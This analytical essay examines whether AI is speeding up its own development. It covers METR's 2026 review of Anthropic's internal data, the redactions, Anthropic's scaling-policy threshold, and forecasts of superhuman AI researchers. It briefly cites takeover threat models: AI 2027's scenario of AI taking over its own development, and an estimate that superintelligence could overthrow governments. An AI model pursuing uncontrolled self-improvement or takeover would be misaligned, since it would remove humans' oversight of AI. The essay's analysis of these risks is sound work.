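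The public ECI later showed the same thing. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in November 2025, four points below Epoch's line, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, just above it. Anthropic's scores thus rose at a rate of 23 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. Among models sold under the Opus name, the rate was about 17 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, up from 14 between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic's models improved unusually fast, but much of the rise came with a new series of models, and part of it was Anthropic catching up with other companies.

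Todd had named in advance some results that would help settle the matter. One was whether Mythos would reach a six-hour horizon at 80% success. Naam reports that METR estimated three hours. Another was whether the next one or two big releases would beat the trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above Epoch's trend line and Fable 5 scored half a point above it, both too close to the line to count as a new trend.

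Naam, writing in September, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he argues against a runaway. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues found in their calibration.

Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Their 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long it would take a person, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. Based on the ECI, Naam would have expected a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long, for OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

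This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how long AI can do research alone, but weaker evidence that progress has stalled. Researchers give better models harder work, so a 15-minute task in July may have been more difficult than one in January. A task also counts as a failure here if a person stepped in once, even if the model saved hours.

Noahpinion's summary of the debate in November, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, includes Naam's argument that there is no sign yet of an acceleration. It also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress requires more research spending. Both claims can be true if Naam's is about 2026 and Garicano and Imas's is about the longer record. Steady progress on the ECI may depend on fast-growing budgets, in which case it is not evidence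 that the software loop could sustain itself.

Todd and Naam disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they addressed different questions. Todd asked whether Anthropic had begun to move faster, and doubted that AI was the main cause. Naam asked whether such gains would be self-reinforcing, and used progress across the whole frontier and OpenAI's task records to argue that they would not. Anthropic could have doubled its pace and Naam could still be right. They do disagree about the future, since Todd thought that even the existing trend would probably lead to an intelligence explosion within three to four years, while Naam doubts that one will happen without a major conceptual breakthrough.

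Newer public data may not resolve this quickly. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so they stop distinguishing between models just as those models reach the capability levels of interest. The public series also leave out unreleased models, so a delayed release makes progress look slower than it was. METR included unreleased models when it used the AECI to estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Even if the public data showed a clear new change in pace, only the companies' own records could separate the effect of AI from other causes.

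## METR's assessment of acceleration inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team searched Anthropic's own records for information missing from the public series, including the scores of unreleased models and the causes of any speedup. In its 5 November report, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can check part of the evidence for the faster pace, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence about its cause.

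### The data METR saw

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the speedup came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to end it. Mowshowitz quotes its list of the data it received, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them
- training compute, and the history of how efficiently the company trained and ran its models
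- headcount, and records of which staff were responsible for which advances
- staff surveys, code output, spending on AI agents, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff

METR called this access unprecedented, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. It therefore relied heavily on scores and records the company had produced. Two Anthropic researchers collected and analysed data for METR and gave its team feedback. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help made the data easier to understand, but also meant METR depended on insiders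 to interpret it.

METR does not work for Anthropic. The Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, published by KSL, reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and credits to run them.

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, which was about 100 pages long. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and state whether its findings depended on that material.

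### How much faster the models improved

METR measured the pace mainly with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, a gain of 10 points a year would become a gain of 19.

That interval applies to one way of analysing the scores. According to Lorica, other ways gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

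Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reuters reported an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.5 times, but METR's own text gives 1.3 to 3, both in the passages Mowshowitz quotes and in uncutnews.ch's German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. This wider range is METR's opinion about the true pace, not the result of a statistical test. What used to be a year's progress would take Anthropic about nine months at 1.3 times the earlier pace and four months at 3 times.

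| Estimate | Pace, earlier rate = 1 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from the AECI | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, from other analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae explains.

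Two of METR's doubts suggest its estimate could be too high. The AECI favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify. If a model improved twice as fast at fixing code that comes with tests, but its judgement about which experiment to run next improved at the old pace, the index would still show a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

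The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it thought the AECI had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become. Anthropic's August risk report contains a possible example. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased system called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of its comparison model on the AECI, which he equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for a particular purpose and didn't give it the usual range of general skills. If so, a general index would miss the ability that matters most for speeding up research. But the test has oddities too, since the newer Mythos 5 scored lower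 than Mythos Preview.

METR did not initially expect a doubling. It explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on training compute, so the other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the doubling anyway, though they still disagreed among themselves. The report is more credible because doubters changed their minds after 11 weeks with the data, though it would be more so if other doubters could look at the same data.

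### Why the public frontier barely moved

Epoch's public index showed no clear change of pace by September 2026, while METR found that Anthropic's had doubled. Both can be right, because a company that speeds up from behind doesn't change the record until it takes the lead. The scores in this example are invented:

| | March 2024 | October 2025 | October 2026 | Points a year, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
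| Best model from any company | 100 | 122 | 136 | 14, then 14 |
| One company's best model | 100 | 116 | 135 | 10, then 19 |

The company nearly doubles its pace, but it is still a point behind at the end, and the line for the best model stays straight. The choice of baseline matters just as much. The company is now 1.9 times as fast as its own earlier pace of 10 points a year, but only 1.36 times as fast as the frontier's existing pace of 14 points a year. Something similar at Anthropic could explain why METR's figure is lower when it includes other companies' models. Claude Opus 4.5 was four points below Epoch's trend line in November 2025, which is consistent with this explanation.

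Catching up can hide a faster pace only for a while. If the company in the example kept gaining 19 points a year, it would take the lead in about three months, and from then on the public frontier would rise faster too. Claude Fable 5 had reached Epoch's line by June 2026, so catching up can't explain much of the difference after that.

Unreleased models can hide a speedup from public indexes. This happens when the speedup is recent or when a company delays releases for longer than it used to. A fixed delay between training and release would shift the public trend line to the right without changing its slope. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR examined, none of which appears in a public index. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

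The unreleased models also help show whether Anthropic's pace changed. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be explained by Mythos being a single large step, with the pace otherwise unchanged. In that case, the models after Mythos would have improved at the old pace, which should have lowered the estimate. Instead, it rose from 1.7 to 1.9. This is evidence of a lasting change, but it comes from only a few months of models.

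Epoch's public chart plots models by release date. If Model 4 were plotted by the date its training ended, it would appear months earlier than if it had been released as a product, and progress would look faster than it was.

### Attributing the speedup to AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Compute may still have contributed a great deal to progress. Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold in each of two years, and its models improve twice as fast in the second year. Compute helped in both years, but it grew at the same rate, so it can't explain why the models improved faster in the second.

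With training compute excluded, the possible causes include hiring, better data, a new training method, more compute for experiments, and help from AI. METR tentatively estimates that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the contributions add up, a doubled pace means that AI added 0.8 times the original pace and everything else added 0.2. AI's part would be 0.24 if the true speedup is only 1.3 times, and 1.6 if it is 3 times. The 80% is therefore of limited use until the size of the speedup is known.

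It also applies only to the end of the period. METR thought that other causes probably played a large role when the pace first rose in late 2025. A one-off cause, such as a new training method, tends to give a burst of progress that then fades, so if the pace stayed high, something else had to sustain it. AI could plausibly have done so, because Anthropic's use of it was growing fast in those months. But a second lucky discovery could have had the same effect.

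One way to separate these explanations is to ask, for each of the ten advances that contributed most to the year's progress, who had the idea, who ran the experiments, and how long the work would have taken without AI. AI would deserve much of the credit if the advances came out of hundreds of experiments that agents ran and that nobody would otherwise have had time for, but little if three senior researchers found them by working much as they did in 2024. METR saw which staff Anthropic credited with which advances, so it had records that could support this analysis.

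Comparing teams would help less. If the teams that use agents most make the fastest progress, the agents may be the cause, or strong teams may be the first to try new tools. A randomised trial inside the company would avoid this problem, but METR's list of data doesn't include one.

METR gave reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration, but Cotra reports that Anthropic redacted them. The public evidence for AI's role is therefore mostly circumstantial: training compute did not grow faster, AI use rose steeply, and the people who saw the records thought this rise was connected to the acceleration.

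METR also had estimates from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff. Employees who used the most capable internal model said that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls very little weight. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

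The company's code figures don't narrow down the uplift either. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the increase in an updated prospectus for its share offering: the average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. When the increase was eightfold, Kwa's method for turning code output into uplift gave nearly the same answer under all his assumptions. For a 45-fold increase, again assuming that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if code and other work are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5) and about 12 if they are good ones (an elasticity of 2). The second figure matches the Slack poll, but it assumes that every extra line was as useful as the old ones, which is hard to believe of a 45-fold increase.

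### Autonomy and bottlenecks

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them rather than by contributing autonomously. METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make the most important contributions on its own, although it saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The report therefore supports the claim that AI is accelerating AI research, but is evidence against the claim that the self-improvement loop already runs without people.

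METR's finding on compounding is weaker. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and inferred from this a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view.

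A bottleneck can also go unnoticed until the other inputs have grown enough for it to limit progress. METR's four bottlenecks don't include human judgement, even though people were still directing the work. Anthropic had reported in June that human code review was holding up its engineers. If AI makes the rest of the research much faster, human decisions about what to try and what to trust may become the bottleneck.

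In the economic models, a shortage of chips for experiments might stop the loop early. METR's finding is some evidence that this had not happened at Anthropic by October 2026. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so economists can't use it to correct their estimates of how well research labour can replace experiment compute.

### The redactions

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

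Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He said Anthropic was still assessing this tradeoff, and that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his.

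METR said plainly that the public can't judge the redacted evidence or reconcile it with evidence from elsewhere, and so has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for such important questions. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. This ambiguity makes the secrecy a bigger problem, because other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently. If it had pointed clearly in one direction, a trusted reader could simply have reported the answer.

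McCandlish's argument is strong when applied to a new training method, which a rival could copy, but weaker for totals such as the growth in research staff or in spending on agents. These totals would help outsiders judge how much of the speedup came from AI, and a rival would learn little from them about how to train a better model. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggested that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

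A second METR report, on Anthropic's August risk report, gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic, which has an interest in impressive numbers, had led METR to an inflated estimate. METR compared the public version of the risk report with a private one and with other non-public data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL.

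### Objections from Ball, Krier and Holtz

Ball's question in his newsletter Hyperdimensional about who specifies the "well-specified tasks" mixes up two sets of tasks. In METR's finding, the well-specified tasks are the ones on which the models got better, such as benchmark problems with clear answers. Someone has to write every benchmark problem, so the phrase is little evidence of who directs the research at Anthropic. It does limit the scope of the doubling, since METR was less sure about broader and vaguer tasks. Ball's conclusion that people still direct the research holds, because METR's finding about AI assistance supports it directly.

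His point about computing power is better. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also relies on inference compute (the computing power used to run its models) for AI-assisted engineering, experiment design, data generation and analysis. Every frontier company has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their AIs as outsiders do.

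None of this contradicts METR's claim that AI caused most of the speedup, because running more agents is one way AI helps. But the number of extra agents needed affects how easily Anthropic could speed up again. If better models let the same number of agents do twice as much useful research, the speedup did not depend on higher spending. If Anthropic had to run twenty times as many agents, the speedup came largely from spending, and another one might require another twentyfold increase. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose far faster than output. METR saw Anthropic's spending on agents over time, so it may be able to tell these cases apart, but readers of the public report cannot.

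Ball also mentions two other sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. He says the group thought that the report lacked empirical rigour, in large part because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's growth in capabilities seemed to follow from even faster growth in its spending on compute.

The complaint about rigour applies less to the estimate of 1.9 than to the 80% attributed to AI or the absence of bottlenecks. METR published the estimate with a confidence interval and with results from less favourable methods, so readers can see how fragile it is. They have no such information about the other two conclusions and should be less confident in them.

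The point about spending conflicts with METR's finding on training compute if the money went into bigger training runs. If it went into experiments and agents instead, the objection is a version of Ball's. The objection also raises the question of how much each unit of progress now costs, which METR's doubling leaves open. A company could improve its models twice as fast while spending four times as much on research, but the self-improvement loop would then depend on continued funding from investors and customers.

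### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic had decided in advance what kind of speedup would count as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated research, which the company can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires that:

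1. Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities. The comparison is both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering is substantially responsible, rather than extra staff, compute or general productivity, so that a continuation of the trend would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

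The policy defines doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years give 81-fold growth, which a doubled pace must deliver in one year. If compute still only triples in that year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient. The policy states that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the pace, for the same reason that Cotra's estimate of uplift is much larger than two.

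On 2 November, three days before METR's report came out, Anthropic said in the updated prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this definition. According to the fuller wording in Infobae, the statement is based on internal estimates and on expectations about future models, not current ones. *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold but was still assessing the data.

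Cotra read METR's report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The second condition is easy to meet, since it requires only that a large role for AI be plausible, and METR thought AI was responsible for most of the speedup. It is much less clear that Anthropic meets the first, because METR's central estimate from the AECI is 1.9, just under two, with an interval that extends well to either side. The policy also compares the new pace with the fastest earlier one, while METR worried that its baseline was unusually slow, and a faster baseline would put Anthropic below the threshold.

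Another feature of the baseline supports Cotra's argument. The policy asks for a period without significant help from AI, but METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude Code. If AI had raised the pace a little by then, the increase over a baseline with no AI would be larger than 1.9. The words "observes or expects" also mean that Anthropic would meet that part of the test if it expected its next models to show a doubling, even before it had measured one.

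Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't rule out others. Her disagreement with Anthropic is small, since she thinks the company has passed the threshold and Anthropic thinks it may be about to. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on how fast the company is progressing and where it stands relative to the policy.

For models past the threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, and produce risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also said in the prospectus that it does not expect it could safely use Claude to design and build new generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It was considering changing the policy to keep people in charge of that work.

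These plans depend on noticing the acceleration in time. Anthropic warned investors that the data it uses to judge its pace arrive late, and that it has not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away.

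## Forecasts and expert surveys

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The group also produced *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In spring 2026, a panel of experts had put a broader milestone around 2050.

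Some of this difference comes from method. Forecasters who extrapolate a measured trend include feedback from AI to AI research only as far as it has already changed the trend. Those who simulate the feedback have to assume how strong it is, and their results depend heavily on that assumption. Survey respondents each make their own assumption and usually don't state it.

### Extending a curve

A September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, extrapolates from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take a person several months. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative, but a slightly slower pace would still fit that date. From the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a four-month doubling time would reach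 about three months of work in early 2028, though METR's original estimate of seven months would delay that until autumn 2029.

This curve doesn't show how fast research would go afterwards. The tenfold rise in pace that the paper calculates would start only after full automation. Adding the paper's year and a half to mid-2028 would be a mistake, because a model that succeeds at half of a set of months-long tasks has not automated research.

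Todd extrapolated Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Chan and colleagues report that the index rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 50% in January 2027 and 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through them, which often describes how a new technology spreads, reaches 50% around the start of October 2026 and 99% around April 2027. The last few per cent could take much longer than either curve implies if they include the decisions that AI is worst at. Since people supervise the research that Claude leads, even 100% would not show that the self-improvement loop runs without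 them.

Cotra starts from METR's doubled pace. Her "naive extrapolation" to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding, which she considers a reasonable default because better models should speed researchers up further. For example, if every two years' worth of ordinary progress doubles Anthropic's pace, then after the first doubling the next two years' worth takes 12 months, the one after that six, and the one after that three. However many of these steps follow the first doubling, they take less than two years in total. If the pace instead stays at twice the old one, a decade's worth of ordinary progress takes five years.

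Even with compounding, progress in this example is modest after one year. Superintelligence would arrive that soon only if the doublings came closer together or if it were only a few years of ordinary progress away. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra also thinks the debate urgently needs far more, and better, concrete evidence. Her one-year figure is best read as the result of a simple assumption, not as a probability she has assigned to the outcome.

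Forecasts that extend a smooth curve can also miss a sudden jump in what models can do. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted by Noahpinion, points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says that in 2026 one solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He expects a similar jump in AI research, because it too rewards great persistence in applying known ideas. The comparison is weaker for research whose results are expensive to check, such as those that need a three-month training run, because a proof can be checked without one.

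### Simulating the loop

Early forecasts of advanced AI did not account for AI speeding up its own development. The Biological Anchors model, for example, estimated how much compute a human-level AI would need and when someone could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains how Tom Davidson added this feedback in 2023. In his simulation, AI does perhaps 1% of the work of building the next AI, then 5%, then 50%, and each increase makes the next one come sooner. He estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

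The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which supports the *AI 2027* scenario, sets out finer steps. The first is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Next is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for the whole research job, followed by a superintelligent AI researcher.

To turn milestones like these into dates, a forecaster needs to estimate how long each step would take people without AI and how many times faster AI makes the research. Suppose people alone would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, and the coder makes research five times as fast. The step takes a little under ten months if the multiplier stays at 5, and less than five months if it climbs steadily to 25 during the step as the systems improve. In that case, the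 next step starts at 25 times the human pace, so work that would have taken people decades might take a year or so.

Nobody has measured these multipliers, because the systems don't exist yet. By its own account, the forecast relies on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Chan and colleagues give one reason to expect large multipliers. They estimate that OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000. That would be enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level models cost no more to run than current ones. But they warn that economists have tested the underlying growth equations on rates of a few per cent a year, and that the equations may not hold for a workforce this large.

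*AI 2027* does not present its scenario as a central forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes 2027 as the most likely single year, with the median later, and places the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a one-in-five chance that development would be as fast or faster. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He accepts that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but thinks working through a specific case is still useful.

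### How the AI 2027 forecasts moved

The group's forecasts first got longer and then much shorter:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland's median for AGI is 2031 |
| July 2025 | He moves it to 2033 |
| November 2025 | He moves it to 2035 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the old model did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo moves his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
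| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

Lifland changed his forecast in July 2025 partly because of corrections to the group's model and partly because of METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than the scenario. His own forecast was now around 2030, while the new model's forecast for superintelligence was 2034.

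According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), much of the delay in the group's forecasts came from assuming a smaller speedup to research than before, for the period before AI can do all the coding. METR later estimated this speedup at Anthropic and found it far higher than the model allowed. If METR is right, the group lengthened its forecasts largely by adjusting this number in the wrong direction.

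The shift back began before METR's report. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward its date for the automated coder, a milestone reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates only slightly earlier but changed the method. The model had used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead saw two large weaknesses in this. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether time horizons are doubling faster than before.

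The second disagreement can move a date by about a year. A horizon of five hours that doubles every four months reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after about 35 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon gets there in about 24 months and would reach infinity at month 40. The blogger Titotal's well-known critique of the *AI 2027* timelines objected to curves of this kind, among other things. Mowshowitz praised the quality of the critique in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

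The preferred replacement was coding uplift. The forecast extrapolates the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help, so a rise from 2 to 3 and then to 5 counts as two doublings. This measure is closer to the quantity of interest than a time horizon, but it has all the problems of asking engineers how productive they feel.

### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold increase in Anthropic's pace due to AI alone. Crediting AI with 80% of the rise to 1.9 gives a similar figure. The estimate put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

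The team then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
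| Continue the trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full simulation, keeping runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The first three methods all give dates before the end of 2028 without counting any further speedup from automation, so the forecast doesn't depend on AI progress feeding on itself. The forecast assumes that research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and judging what they mean, will keep improving at the recent rate. The public evidence for that is limited. METR found that AI was mostly assisting researchers at Anthropic, and METR was least sure about progress on tasks without clear answers.

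Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate from it. An error in METR's figure would change several rows of the table at once. At the bottom of METR's range, a pace of 1.3 with 80% of the rise due to AI gives an AI speedup of 1.24. That is close to the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues tried as the figure for May, so the speedup would have barely changed since the spring.

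The last row needs the most care because the team kept only the simulation runs that reached a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. These are mostly runs with unusually capable AI researchers or unusually strong feedback, so they also reach the next milestone soon. If the real speedup had a cause that the simulation leaves out, such as a new training method that worked very well, these runs reach the speedup for the wrong reason and the February 2027 date means little. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later. The team had few firm conclusions about why the model had failed, and published quickly with a warning that the modelling might contain errors.

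They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

Other forecasters varied more in their reactions. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gave a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He thought many people were now making changes they should have made months earlier, and that some were going too far. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, estimated a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

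These people read the same report and often read each other's drafts. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with her article, and Mother Jones reports that she and Christiano are married. Their agreement is some evidence that METR's finding has the implications they describe, but it shouldn't count as several independent confirmations.

### What the polls asked

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) polled a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median forecast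 for the year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

The even chance of arrival by 2050 applies only if arrival happens this century, a condition that is easy to miss. Combined with the 80% chance of arrival this century, it puts the overall chance by 2050 at about 40%. This is approximate because the medians of two questions can't strictly be multiplied. Neither question asks whether AI will speed up its own development, so a respondent who expects a powerful feedback loop starting in 2045 and one who expects steady progress without a loop can give the same year.

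In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and asked them directly about recursive self-improvement. It presented an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Most respondents thought there was about an even chance or better that this argument was broadly correct. They could believe this and still think automation is decades away, because the argument concerns what happens after automation.

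METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot study of questions about the effects of faster AI research. These are more useful than questions about the date of AGI because they let respondents judge how likely the acceleration is separately from how much it would change. The paper notes that, if trends hold, AI may match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade.

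### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Some people who study the same evidence give very different dates because they are forecasting different things. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately gives an even chance that such AI would take less than ten years to do half of those jobs in practice. His answer to a survey question could easily shift by a decade if the question is vague about whether AI must be able to do the work or must actually be doing it.

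The table compares his median with other central forecasts.

| Milestone | Forecast | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces all of a company's AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "General" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander | 2034 |
| AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | FRI experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
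| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2116 |

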